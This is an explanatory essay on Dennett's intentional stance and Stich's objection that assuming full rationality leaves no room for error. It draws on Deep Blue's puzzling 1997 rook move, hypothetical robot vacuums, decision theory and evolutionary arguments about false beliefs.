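# Assuming rationality or optimal design when explaining minds and AI systems

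## What it means to assume that a system is rational or well designed

People often explain what a person, animal or machine does by assuming that it acts sensibly on what it knows to get what it wants. Economists reason this way about buyers and sellers, biologists about foraging birds, and chess players about their opponents. But people, animals and machines all make mistakes, so the assumption is not strictly true of any of them. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much that matters. Some regard the assumption as a harmless simplification or a useful research method. Others hold that nothing could have beliefs without being largely rational, and still others think the assumption is an error.

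The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this debate much of its vocabulary. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three approaches, which he called stances, that someone playing chess against a computer could take to predict its next move. A move by a later and much stronger machine shows how the stances differ.

### Three stances towards one chess move

On 3 May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played the first game of a rematch against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. On move 44 Deep Blue, in a losing position, moved a rook from d5 to d1. Kasparov won the game, but the rook move puzzled him.

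Someone who takes the physical stance predicts that move from the state of the machine's circuits and the laws of nature. In principle, they could trace the electrical effects of Kasparov's last move through the hardware to the computer's reply. Dennett thought this would take a hopeless amount of labour for a chess computer, and noted that people mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns with an obvious cause. For example, nobody needs to know a computer's program to predict that it won't respond without power.

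The design stance sets aside a system's physics and relies on how the system is meant to work. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, described how the machine worked in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006). It searched through possible continuations and scored positions using some 8,000 patterns built into its chips. The team first set the patterns' values by rough judgement, then retuned them against strong players. Deep Blue chose the continuation that scored best. Anyone who could follow these steps could predict the move, provided each part worked as designed. In practice nobody can follow them fast enough, and Dennett had already remarked in 1971 that the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict this way.

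The intentional stance treats the machine as a rational agent. The opponent works out Black's best move, given the rules, the aim of winning and what the machine has registered about the position, and expects the machine to play it.

Kasparov seems to have applied the same stance in reverse, looking for the reason behind a move already made. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston recounts the writer Nate Silver's argument that Kasparov took the odd rook move for a sign of superior intelligence. The designers later said that the move came from a bug. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports one designer's account that a glitch kept the machine from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it played a random one instead. How much this affected Kasparov's later play is unknown. If he did look for a deep reason, that was sensible, since in Campbell's experience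 with debugged chess programs, a strange move is "almost always a good move rather than a bug".

Dennett regarded the choice between stances as practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) describe the usual order of switching between stances in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*. An observer who finds that a system does not behave rationally falls back on the design stance, and one who finds a faulty part falls back on the physical stance.

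### Dennett's rules for beliefs, desires and acts

To use the intentional stance an observer has to decide which beliefs and desires to ascribe. Dennett offered three rough rules for this, which Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay that first appeared in 1981, quotes in shortened form. In substance they run:

1. Ascribe the beliefs that the system ought to have, given what it can perceive, what it needs to know and what has happened to it. In general these will be true and relevant to its life.
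2. Ascribe the desires that it ought to have, given its biological needs and the most practicable means of meeting them.
3. Expect the system to do whatever a rational agent would do if it believed and wanted those things.

Dennett's 1971 paper describes a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on its left and cheese at the one on its right. The mouse ought to believe that both are there, since they are in plain view and matter to it. It also ought to want food and want to avoid being eaten. An observer who assumes the mouse is rational can therefore predict that it will go right, without having studied mice or mazes.

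These rules depend mostly on the word "ought". In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) allows for false beliefs but requires a special story to explain each one. A man may falsely believe that there is a snake on the barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one. Strange or harmful desires need a similar story. When judging reasoning, the observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate", much as a chess player starts with a high regard for an unfamiliar program and lowers it as weaknesses show.

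### Three assumptions that come apart

In Dennett's 1971 paper, predicting a chess computer from the intentional stance involves assuming both that the machine will function as designed and that the design is optimal. Dennett adds that rationality, at this point in his argument, means only optimal design relative to a goal and a set of constraints. Freedom from breakdown, good design and good reasoning are different assumptions, though these passages can make them look like one. The boundary between the design and intentional stances also differs between texts. For Vermaas and colleagues, the design stance already assumes that the parts are optimally suited to their functions, while in Dennett's paper it assumes only that each part functions properly.

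Freedom from malfunction, optimal design, and full rationality are three different assumptions about a system. A system is free of malfunction if it works as its design specifies. Its design is optimal if no available alternative would serve its purpose better. It is fully rational if its beliefs are consistent and include all their logical consequences, and it always chooses the best act given its beliefs and desires.

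Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, explains the intentional stance using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. When its battery light comes on and it turns towards the kitchen, an observer supposes that it wants to recharge, believes it is short of power, and believes its charging dock is in the kitchen. A few changes to this robot are enough to distinguish the three assumptions.

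Suppose the robot works exactly as its makers intended, but they built it to turn at random whenever it hits a chair leg, although a model that maps the room would have cost no more. The robot is poorly designed, even though nothing in it has broken. The model that maps the room is as well designed as any on sale, but it will go round in circles if hair jams one of its wheels.

Rationality is distinct from both. If dust covers the dirt sensor, it registers a clean floor even when the floor is dirty, so the robot stops cleaning and heads for its dock. The sensor has failed, but the robot's reasoning is still sound, because a robot that believes the floor is clean and has the usual desires should return to its dock.

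A system can also be well designed without being fully rational. Suppose a cleaning robot's memory holds two records, that its dock is in the kitchen and that the kitchen door is shut. Together they imply that the robot can't reach the dock, so it should beep for help while it still has power. But its makers left out the step that would combine the records, because constant cross-checking drains the battery and the door is rarely shut. The robot drives to the door and its battery runs out. Every part worked and, if the makers calculated correctly, no available design would have cleaned more floor over the year, even though the robot failed to draw an obvious conclusion from its own information.

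Two of these assumptions also say little until someone fills in a blank. "No malfunction" needs a level of description. Measured against the aim of playing the best-scoring move, Deep Blue malfunctioned on move 44. Measured against the code as written, it may have executed every instruction correctly, in which case the fault lay in the design. (Flaws of this kind can stay hidden for a long time. Campbell recalled that chess programs with horrendous errors in their code still tended to play reasonable moves, because the search made up for them.)

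Behaviour can be optimal only relative to a purpose. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, use the term performance measure for the criteria by which an agent counts as successful. If a robot earns one point per clean square per minute, it loses nothing by moving back and forth over a clean floor. If it also loses a point for each movement, the same behaviour is suboptimal performance, meaning behaviour that falls short of the best available by a stated standard.

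Datteri also distinguishes ascribing mental states from ascribing rationality. An observer might think that the robot wants to recharge, believes that the dock is in the kitchen, and follows a fixed rule of turning towards whichever room it believes the dock is in whenever it wants to recharge. The observer can then predict that the robot will turn towards the kitchen without considering whether that would be rational. The observer could also ascribe a rule of bad logic and predict from that.

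### What full rationality demands

A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. A set can be inconsistent even if no two of its beliefs contradict each other. For example, a system might believe that the dock is in the kitchen or the hall, that it is not in the kitchen, and that it is not in the hall. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

A set of beliefs has deductive closure if it already contains everything that follows logically from its members. Closure exposes the hidden conflict about the dock, since the first two beliefs imply that the dock is in the hall, which contradicts the third. But no finite mind could achieve closure by storing each belief separately, because every belief has endlessly many implications. For example, "the dock is in the kitchen" implies that the dock is in the kitchen or the moon is made of cheese. Dennett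 answers in *True Believers* that an observer needs only the implications relevant to the system's current situation.

Expected utility is the usual measure of the best act when outcomes are uncertain. For each act, one multiplies the utility of every possible outcome (a number for how much the agent values it) by the probability of that outcome given the act, and adds up the products:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

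Suppose the robot is low on power and can either dock now or finish the hall first. Docking now is safe but leaves the hall half done, which has a utility of 6. Finishing the hall and then reaching the dock has a utility of 10, and running out of power on the way has a utility of 0. If the battery has a 0.5 chance of lasting, finishing the hall first has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot should dock. If the chance is 0.7, the expected utility rises to 7, so the robot should finish the hall. The two options are equally good at 0.6. Docking at 0.5 is rational even if the battery would have lasted, because rationality depends on the information the agent had when it chose, not on the outcome.

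Dennett did not commit to all of this. As Datteri points out, he never tied the intentional stance to decision theory, the study of such choices, and he later declined to define rationality, saying only that it is neither deductive closure nor logical consistency. This leaves his assumption of rationality vague. Until someone specifies the possible acts, the probabilities and the utilities, two observers who both assume "it will do the rational thing" may make different predictions.

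Psychologists and linguists distinguish a system's competence, which is what it is able to do, from its performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion, when memory, attention or other conditions may interfere. This distinction helps to sort the ways real systems fall short of full rationality. A robot that can find its dock from any room keeps that competence even when a covered camera stops it from getting there. Assuming that a real system is fully rational is at best an idealisation, which is a deliberately false assumption made to predict, explain or understand something, as when a physicist leaves out air resistance. Whether the idealisation is sound depends on what it is used for.

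### Four jobs for one assumption

People use the assumption of rationality to predict behaviour, to settle what a system believes, to explain why it behaves as it does, and to guide research. An argument against one of these uses may not apply to the others. For example, Stich's objection that full rationality leaves no room for error bears most directly on using the assumption to settle what people believe. Chess players could accept the objection and still predict their opponents' moves by assuming that they are rational.

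When the assumption is used for prediction, the forecasts only have to come true often enough. Dennett was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. Making this forecast requires assuming that mathematicians are good at getting the answer and want to get it right, but it doesn't require a theory of how they multiply. The method fails when the goals are unclear or the forecaster cannot work out the best move. Dennett called such predictions precarious even for chess computers.

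We have no independent record of a system's beliefs to check our interpretation against. If a man is standing under a tree, we can infer that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry, and we can infer that he wants to stay dry only if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett avoids this circularity by assuming that people in general have the beliefs and desires they ought to have. He refuses to make a permitted amount of error part of the concept of belief. Similarly, he says, if poor chess players make an average of three unnoticed illegal moves a game, they are not playing a variant of chess that allows three illegal moves.

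The assumption that a system is rational may be stronger than a claim about the standards it should meet. In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels accept that anyone with beliefs ought to hold them rationally, but they distinguish this from the stronger view that anyone with beliefs must, to some extent, actually do so. Only the stronger view is a rationality constraint, a claim that nothing counts as having beliefs unless it is at least minimally rational.

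An explanation has to do more than predict correctly. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both act just like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes are modelled on Mary's, while Sally computes the same outputs by a quite different method. Mary's beliefs and desires can be used to predict the behaviour of all three equally well, so successful prediction cannot show which kind of process produces the behaviour. Dennett himself says that a theory that assumes rationality is empty as psychology, because rationality is what psychology has to explain.

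Dennett nonetheless recommended the assumption to researchers. A scientist who calls a nerve impulse a "message" tacitly assumes that something in the brain can read it, and so takes out what Dennett called a loan of intelligence. The scientist repays the loan by finding a mechanism that responds suitably to the impulse without understanding anything. On his account, artificial intelligence research works the same way. It starts with a problem described in terms of knowledge and decisions and ends with a program that approximates the best solution. Imagining a rational agent at the start may lead a researcher to look in the right place, even if the finished mechanism contains nothing that resembles one.

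## Stich's objection that full rationality leaves no room for error

An occasional wrong prediction is tolerable if we assume rationality only to predict behaviour, but Dennett also hoped to define belief, desire and the rest of our everyday mental vocabulary in terms of "intentional systems". An intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict from the intentional stance. In 1981 the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that these definitions would fail because people make mistakes that ideally rational systems wouldn't.

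Dennett compared his project to Alonzo Church's proposal in mathematics. Mathematicians had a rough idea of an "effective procedure", a method that anyone could carry out mechanically, and Church proposed identifying it with a precise notion that amounts to what a Turing machine can compute. Nobody can prove that the two match, since one is informal, but the proposal won general acceptance. Dennett wanted to do the same for belief. He didn't expect a perfect match, because he thought everyday ideas about the mind were untidy and possibly incoherent, so he promised only to keep the parts worth caring about.

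One of those parts was moral responsibility. A person without beliefs or intentions could not act responsibly, and some theories of the mind allow for science to discover that nobody has any. Suppose that believing snow is white has to be one particular type of brain state. If researchers found no brain state common to everyone who supposedly holds the belief, it would follow that nobody holds it. Dennett's definition involves no claim about how a believer's brain works, so discoveries about brains could hardly show that people have no beliefs.

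Stich found this project exciting, but he objected that the new notion of belief leaves out too much of what we say about one another, including much that bears on responsibility.

### Why an ideal believer cannot miscalculate

Stich starts from the premise that an intentional system has the beliefs it ought to have. It ought to hold no contradictory beliefs and to believe whatever follows from the beliefs it has. An intentional system therefore never contradicts itself or overlooks a consequence, but people do both. So if "belief" means the kind of belief intentional systems have, we can no longer say that someone reasoned badly, forgot to take a known fact into account, or learned to avoid an earlier mistake.

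Stich's objection is about what we would be able to describe if we assumed that people are fully rational. It would hold even if each of us made only one mistake a year.

Stich imagines an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. Perhaps the on-board computer was down and he made an error working out the setting by hand. Or perhaps he knew that a nearby asteroid's gravity was affecting the craft but forgot to allow for it. Both are ordinary explanations, like those we give when we call someone absent-minded or excuse them for a slip.

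Dennett makes room for false beliefs like that of the man who thinks there is a snake on the barstool. The man is wrong about what he sees, but he reasons sensibly from how things look to him. Neither explanation of the astronaut's mistake fits this account, because the astronaut saw everything correctly. If he miscalculated, he started from true beliefs and reached a false one by bad arithmetic. If he forgot the asteroid, he had the fact he needed and didn't use it. Both are mistakes in reasoning, which an ideal system can't make.

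Stich makes a similar point about desires. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he wants a chocolate bar, so he buys it and eats it. Brown collects spiders. He dislikes hot weather and doesn't find spiders especially pretty, yet he plans a holiday in the Nevada desert to look for a species he lacks. Smith's desire seems plainly irrational. It would be odd to say that Brown *ought* to want that spider, even though wanting it doesn't seem irrational. On Dennett's account, an intentional system has only the desires it ought to have, so his notion of wanting applies to neither man. Brown may be the more awkward case, because he hasn't made a mistake and many hobbies resemble his.

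By 1981 psychologists had a large and growing literature on the predictable ways people reason badly, nearly all of it written in the everyday language of belief. Stich says that Dennett's definition would make the hypotheses in this literature incoherent before anyone had tested them.

### The hard line

Stich found two replies in Dennett's work, often in the same paper, and named them the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, Dennett keeps the ideal definition and plays down how far it is from ordinary belief, arguing that ordinary talk about beliefs also breaks down when people stop being rational. If someone doesn't do what we predicted, we first suppose that he didn't hear, doesn't know English, or wanted something else, and only then question his rationality. In extreme cases, if we know enough about how he tends to respond, we stop talking about his beliefs and predict his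 behaviour from a kind of design stance, which Dennett says is how we sometimes treat the insane.

Dennett knew that people predict one another's mistakes. A chess player, for example, might predict that an opponent will forget about a knight as soon as the queen moves. But Dennett thought that these predictions rested on loose generalisations about human frailty, and that anyone who found rigorous support for them would end up restating them as predictions from the design or physical stance.

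Stich replies that Dennett is wrong about how we usually explain mistakes. Suppose a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change. Stich would first assume that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. The astronaut's case shows that we *can* explain behaviour by bad reasoning, and the lemonade seller's shows that this is often the first explanation we think of. We react the same way when an adult fails one of the puzzles psychologists use to study reasoning.

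Dennett had also written that when someone sincerely avows contradictory beliefs, "there is no coherent intentional description of such an impasse". Stich points out that this is true by definition, and so settles nothing, if an intentional description has to describe an ideal system. If it means a description in terms of ordinary beliefs and desires, the claim is false, since anyone can describe in those terms a man who has miscalculated his bank balance.

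Stich's other two cases are about blame. Oscar is an engineer whose job is to halt any operation at his factory that might cause an explosion. Three years after an explosion there, a board of inquiry asks him why he didn't prevent it. An expert has testified that Oscar's data logically entailed a certain equation, which any competent safety engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble. Oscar has a good defence, because nobody knew at the time that the data entailed the equation. Showing this requires a theorem that a Cambridge professor proved six months after the accident.

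If Oscar believed everything that followed from his data, then he believed the equation, and the board should conclude that he saw the danger and did nothing. That conclusion would be absurd and unjust. Oscar's case goes further than the astronaut's because Oscar made no mistake in his reasoning, yet deductive closure still misdescribes his beliefs.

Otto, a more junior employee, has to memorise a list of instructions, including one to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. Perhaps he was asleep, had never learned the list, or had a sinister motive. But suppose he says he had memorised the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Nobody would accept this as an excuse. Here we do look for a hidden belief or motive, as Dennett said we would, and if we can't find one we hardly know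 what to make of Otto.

Otto's case is therefore a limited concession to Dennett. Otto and Oscar both failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they knew, but Oscar needed an undiscovered theorem to reach his, while Otto needed only one obvious step. Dennett had cited the philosopher W. V. Quine in support of his doubts about ascribing inconsistent beliefs, but Stich reads Quine as saying only that *obvious* inconsistency is a sign that the interpreter has gone wrong. Stich based his own account of belief on the observation that we can easily describe the kinds of mistake we make ourselves. The hard line is plausible for Otto, but Stich's objection relies only on familiar mistakes like our own.

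Dennett sometimes suggested that natural selection keeps real creatures close to fully rational. If that were true, the gap between his definition and ordinary belief would matter less, but it would still exist.

### The soft line and the chess rule

On the soft line, Dennett would admit the gap and adapt the theory to it. Starting from the ideal system, researchers could describe a family of imperfect ones, each with particular limits on memory or reasoning, and find out which best predicts a given person or species. The phrase "imperfect intentional systems" is Stich's, but Dennett had already sketched the idea. Let T be the set of steps by which a system gets from one belief to another. T contains every valid step in an ideally rational system and fewer in a real one, but it must contain some for the system to count as intentional. If we knew a system's T and one of its beliefs, we could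 work out others.

This explains why Oscar doesn't believe the equation. His T contains the steps that a good engineer can take but not the one that depends on the missing theorem. The lemonade seller is harder to explain. Removing valid steps from T explains why somebody fails to reach a conclusion, but the boy reached a wrong one. To predict that, T would also need some faulty steps, and Dennett's sketch mentions only a smaller set. A researcher could add faulty steps, but would have to find each one by watching the boy do sums, since no theory of rationality could supply it.

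Dennett himself asked what could justify choosing one such set as *the* set for belief, whether for a single system, for ten-year-old girls or for everyone on Earth. This doubt prompted his comparison with a chess rule that permits a fixed number of illegal moves.

The comparison with chess shows that frequent mistakes don't change a standard, but we can describe a mistake without permitting it. A scorekeeper can accurately record that White moved a bishop like a knight, even though the move was illegal. Stich wants to describe errors in thinking the same way, for example by saying that a man knew about the asteroid and left it out of his sum. A theory of imperfect systems would let him say this without calling the omission rational. The comparison also makes rationality look more settled than it is. Chess has a rulebook that determines which moves are illegal, while Dennett himself thought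 the general theory of rationality was in its infancy.

In a later paper Dennett was more sympathetic to the soft line. He granted that people use what they have learned about one another to add to and correct their predictions, but he insisted that this knowledge supplements a basic framework of rational norms. Stich preferred this to the hard line and said that it resembled a view he had defended himself. He still objected to the rational norms and to Dennett's instrumentalism, which in this debate is the view that beliefs are useful fictions for predicting behaviour and need not correspond to anything inside the head.

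Stich used one of Dennett's own remarks against instrumentalism. Dennett had said that startling discoveries could upset our views about who has beliefs, for instance if some "people" turned out to be organic puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stich asked why this should matter to an instrumentalist, since the puppets' behaviour would be just as easy to predict from the intentional stance as before, and they would therefore still be intentional systems. If we would refuse to treat them as believers or as responsible agents, then the notion of belief that matters for responsibility must involve more than successful prediction. Stich admitted that he was relying on a hunch and could not offer much of an argument for it.

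Dennett came to regard using the word "instrumentalism" as a tactical error, as Stich noted in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*. In a much later reply to a commentary by David Baßler, Dennett wrote that intentional phenomena are real in their own way, and that any beings who fail to discover these patterns are missing something important. The puppets remain a problem for him, though, because their behaviour would show the same patterns as ours.

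### What ought a frog to believe?

For most of his essay Stich grants that we have, or could readily build, a theory of what it is rational to believe and want. At the end he withdraws this assumption. He asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his theory of vortices, according to which whirling matter carries the planets round the sun. The theory was false, and on Dennett's first rule a system's beliefs should in general be true. But Descartes worked before Newton and may have had nothing better to believe. Stich also asks whether Nixon ought to have believed that he would not be impeached, whether William James ought to have believed that there is a personal God, and whether all people should have perfect memories and keep every belief for life unless they come across evidence against it. He thinks these questions are hard, and also that we barely know what they mean.

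Dennett's theory also has to cover animals, where the questions are even more obscure. Suppose a fly passes on a frog's right. Should the frog believe that there is an insect there, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue in a certain way will put something tasty in its mouth? If flies of this species give frogs acute indigestion, should the frog believe that, and does it matter how many other frogs it has seen suffer after eating one? Stich also asks whether he should want to father as many offspring as possible, and whether the frog should.

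The obscurity arises partly because we judge beliefs in different ways. Sometimes we ask whether a belief would help a creature survive, and sometimes we appeal to logic or decision theory, and the answers often conflict. Logic is also little help with most of Stich's questions, since Descartes, for example, could have obeyed every rule of logic whether or not he believed in vortices.

Forecasters can ignore some of Stich's objection. All the beliefs he suggests for the frog lead to the same flick of the tongue, so predicting the flick doesn't require choosing between them. The objection is more serious when we use the assumption of rationality to settle what a system believes, because then we need to choose between "insect" and "food". It can also make predictions harder. Someone trying to forecast in early 1974 whether Nixon would resign needed to know how likely Nixon thought impeachment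 was. Assuming that he thought it as likely as he should have would not have helped much.

### Dennett returns to the lemonade stand

In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, Dennett (1981) replied to Stich by reexamining the lemonade case. He accepts that the boy made a mistake but argues that no exact belief explains it. Suppose a glass costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy hands back a dime and a penny, which is 11 cents instead of 13. He might have believed that 25 minus 12 is 11, but he may well answer 13 if asked. He might have believed that he was handing over 13 cents, but he can see the coins and knows what they are worth. He might have had the wrong price in mind, but he wrote the sign himself. Each explanation conflicts with something else he seems to believe, and we can remove the conflict only by attributing to him another odd belief that needs its own explanation.

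If this is right, the boy is not a clear counterexample, because we find no definite irrational belief when we look closely at his mistake. We can also still predict much of what he does next by treating him as rational. He believes that he has given the right change and he doesn't want to cheat anyone, so if the customer points out the error, he will probably look surprised, apologise and hand over two more cents. To explain the mistake itself, we need the design stance, because we would have to know how he does sums.

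This is a better defence than the hard line as Stich described it, since Dennett no longer has to claim that we look first for a hidden motive. But it doesn't quite meet the objection. Stich attributed the boy's mistake to a lack of skill at sums, not to a belief. The astronaut's case makes this clearer. He has an exact belief about the correct setting, because he has just written the number down. But we can't find an earlier belief that would have made the wrong number reasonable, and we shouldn't expect to, because he miscalculated.

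That leaves a narrower disagreement about whether "he miscalculated" belongs to the same kind of explanation as "he believed" and "he wanted". Stich thinks it obviously does, since people use all three together to explain what someone did. Dennett thinks that saying someone miscalculated is a first step towards describing how his mind works, and so towards leaving the intentional stance.

Dennett also denies Stich's premise that rationality means deductive closure or logical consistency. There are good reasons to drop both requirements. Oscar's case and the limits of finite minds count against closure. Consistency can also be too much to ask. A careful historian may believe every sentence in her new book and also believe, because all her earlier books contained errors, that this one contains at least one. Her beliefs can't all be true, but it would be strange to call her irrational.

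Once Dennett drops closure, Oscar is no longer a problem for him, because Oscar can be rational without believing the equation. The astronaut is still a problem, because any standard of rationality worth having will count it as a mistake to forget a visible asteroid when working out how to steer past it.

Dennett's refusal to offer a replacement definition of rationality need not defeat his view, since people can often recognise a stupid move in chess without a theory of good play. But we would need a definition to answer Stich's questions about Descartes and the frog, so they remain open.

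Dennett described the assumption more cautiously in his reply to Baßler. He wrote that his theory "presupposes, tactically" that anything we treat as an intentional system has an optimal design for reaching certain goals, quoting Baßler's words about optimal design with approval. Baßler adds that when a system departs from the best course, we can often correct for this by ascribing a false belief to it or introducing some other abstract entity. Dennett called the theory a competence model, which doesn't address implementation or performance. A competence model of subtraction, for example, would give 13 as the answer to 25 minus 12, but nobody could use it to predict how long a child will take over the sum or how often she will get it wrong.

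In these terms, the astronaut's miscalculation and the boy's wrong change are failures of performance, and Dennett can agree that his theory doesn't describe them. This position is more modest than the one Stich attacked and much easier to defend. But Dennett had promised to keep the parts of everyday psychology worth caring about, and excuses and blame often depend on performance. A board of inquiry investigating Otto wants to know what he noticed and thought when the light flashed, and learning that he was capable of following the instruction won't help it much. If the theory leaves out what people notice and think in such moments, something else has to supply it.

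### Does the reply rescue prediction?

*Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad* (2016), a critique of Dennett's theory, quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called assumptions of rationality heuristic idealisations, justified only if they lead, by and large, to true predictions. That is a fair test, but it may be hard to apply. When a prediction fails, Dennett has us revise the beliefs and desires we ascribed before we question the system's rationality. According to the paper, his commitment to rationality is so strong that we must always blame our own method of prediction, never irrationality in the system. If so, nothing a system did could count against the assumption of rationality.

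That seems too quick, because each revision has consequences that we can check. If the boy thinks that a quarter is worth 23 cents, he should give two cents too little to every customer who pays with one, and he should be willing to swap a quarter for 23 pennies. If he is cheating, his errors should nearly all be in his own favour. If he is bad at sums, he should sometimes give too much change and do worse when the price is an awkward number. An afternoon at the stand would probably be enough to decide between these explanations. An observer who is willing to give up the ones that keep the boy rational could easily find reason to do so.

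But suppose the boy does turn out to be bad at sums. A forecaster who knows this will expect mistakes when the sums are hard, and will do better than one who expects the right change every time. Her advantage comes from what she has learned about the boy, and the assumption of rationality contributes nothing to it. She could do better still if she knew his method. For example, some children subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, even when the smaller digit is on top. Such a child will get 35 for 42 minus 17, and anyone who knows the habit can predict that exact answer.

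Dennett could say that this child has a false belief about how to subtract and is following it, which would bring the error back within the intentional stance. Or he could say that the forecaster has switched to the design stance. The prediction and the evidence for it are the same either way. A one-off slip like the astronaut's is different, because he knew how to do the calculation. If we ascribed to him a false belief about the method, we would predict that he will make the same error next time, and he probably won't.

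Dennett's refusal to define rationality matters more in some cases than in others. With deductive closure, the assumption gave definite but wrong predictions about Stich's characters, namely that the astronaut would set the controls correctly and that Oscar would halt the operation. Without closure or a definition to replace it, the forecaster has to judge what a sensible person would notice and conclude. This is often easy, since everyone expects a mathematician to know what seven times five is and an honest boy to hand over the missing two cents. In these cases Dennett's looser assumption supports forecasts as firm as those from the strict one.

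Assuming that someone is rational supports much weaker forecasts when observers disagree about what is sensible. In early 1974, one person who assumed that Nixon was rational could have predicted that he would resign, and another that he would fight on. Whichever he did, one of them could have called it the rational choice afterwards. To make a forecast that could turn out wrong, each would have had to state beforehand what information Nixon would take into account and what he would conclude from it, because assuming he was rational doesn't settle either point.

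In 1971 Dennett argued that we must assume a system believes what follows from its beliefs, because otherwise we could never rule out its doing something utterly stupid, and so could not predict it at all. Having since dropped this assumption of closure, he needs another way to rule out stupid acts. The obvious one is to use our knowledge of which conclusions people usually draw and which they tend to miss. That knowledge would let us predict that Otto will order the evacuation and that Oscar won't spot the equation. Relying on it would also bring Dennett close to the soft line.

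## Whether evolution or training makes optimal design a safe assumption

Dennett hinted that natural selection keeps creatures close to fully rational when he considered whether we could take the intentional stance towards strange creatures on another planet. He answered that we could, provided we had reason to suppose that natural selection had been at work there. He didn't explain in detail why selection would be enough. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, pieced together an argument from hints by Dennett and others:

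1. True beliefs generally help an organism to cope with its surroundings, so natural selection favours ways of forming beliefs that generally yield true ones.
2. A way of forming beliefs that generally yields true ones is rational.
3. Natural selection therefore favours rational ways of forming beliefs, and creatures with a long history of selection, including human beings, will be nearly rational.

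If this argument were sound, an observer could predict the aliens' behaviour without knowing any of their biology, and psychologists who report that people reason badly in systematic ways would have to be misreading their results. Stich rejects both premises. But the argument he attacks is his own reconstruction, because Dennett had cheerfully admitted to leaving the link between rationality and evolution too open-ended to argue against efficiently.

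### Useful mistakes about food

Stich's main evidence against the claim that selection favours true beliefs comes from experiments on rats. John Garcia and his co-workers gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, then exposed them to enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode, the rats strongly avoided that flavour. Other laboratories got the same result when as much as twelve hours passed between the meal and the radiation. The rats did not avoid the cage where they had eaten, or food pellets of an unusual size. If they had eaten two foods before falling ill, whether they later avoided a food depended much more on its novelty than on how recently they had eaten it.

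A rat in this state behaves as if it believes that anything with the same taste will make it deathly ill. In the laboratory that belief is false, because the radiation caused the illness. Stich suspects that it is usually false in the wild too, since rats probably catch many of their acute illnesses from viruses and bacteria that don't travel in food. He had no figures on this and says he doesn't need them. If his guess were right, no biologist would be puzzled, because a rat loses little by avoiding harmless food and may die if it eats poison.

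Suppose, for example, that an animal finds a berry like one it ate before falling ill, and there is a 5% chance that the berry is poisonous. The animal would lose 100 units of fitness (its prospects of surviving and reproducing) if it fell ill, and 2 units if it missed a safe meal.

Expected cost of eating = 0.05 × 100 = 5

Expected cost of avoiding = 0.95 × 2 = 1.9

The animal does better to avoid the berry, even though 19 out of 20 such berries are safe. If p is the chance of poison, the expected losses from eating and avoiding the berry are equal when 100p = 2(1 − p), which happens when p is just under 2%. Above that level, an animal that treats every such berry as poisonous will do better than one that eats whatever is probably safe.

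But the animal doesn't need a false belief to get this benefit. If it accurately judges that the berry has a 5% chance of being poisonous, and correctly weighs the harm of poisoning against the loss of a meal, it will also leave the berry alone. McKay and Dennett (2009) make this reply in *The evolution of misbelief*, using the example of crossing a road. People who are almost certain that no car is coming still look both ways, because one might be and looking takes little effort. If they had to bet their lives on whether the road was clear, they would bet that it was, so they don't falsely believe that a car is coming.

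Changing how harmful each mistake is can therefore help distinguish a false belief from a cautious policy. Suppose the animal is so hungry that missing a meal would do 10 units of harm instead of 2. The expected harm is now 9.5 from avoiding the berry and still 5 from eating it. An animal with an accurate belief will therefore eat the berry, while one that is certain it is poisonous will still refuse.

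Stich anticipated a similar complaint, that the rats have acquired an aversion and not a belief. He answered that selection could produce inferences that are usually wrong just as easily as it produces aversions to foods that are mostly harmless. This shows that selection doesn't guarantee true beliefs, but the rats are weak evidence that it has actually favoured false ones. It may also be unclear whether a rat falsely believes that the food is poisonous or correctly believes that it might be. A creature that weighs the chance of poisoning against the harm of being poisoned and the loss of food needs more elaborate machinery than one that simply avoids a taste. If a rat has only the simpler machinery, the question may have no answer.

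### The false beliefs that McKay and Dennett accept

McKay, a psychologist, and Dennett asked whether selection had ever favoured false beliefs for their own sake. They looked for beliefs that people form when their minds are working normally, that are more than cautious policies, and that are useful in themselves. A smoke detector shows why they added the last condition. A very sensitive detector is better than one that misses fires, but its false alarms do nobody any good. In the same way, a bias towards less harmful mistakes may be useful even if each mistake does a little harm.

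McKay and Dennett reject several proposed examples of adaptive false beliefs because they see the beliefs as by-products of useful systems. For example, patients sometimes recover after taking a sham treatment that they believe in. McKay and Dennett draw on the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's explanation that the body holds back some defences that use a lot of its resources until there are signs that help has arrived. Those signs were usually reliable in the past. A sham pill sets off the same response, which makes the patient's false belief a by-product of this system.

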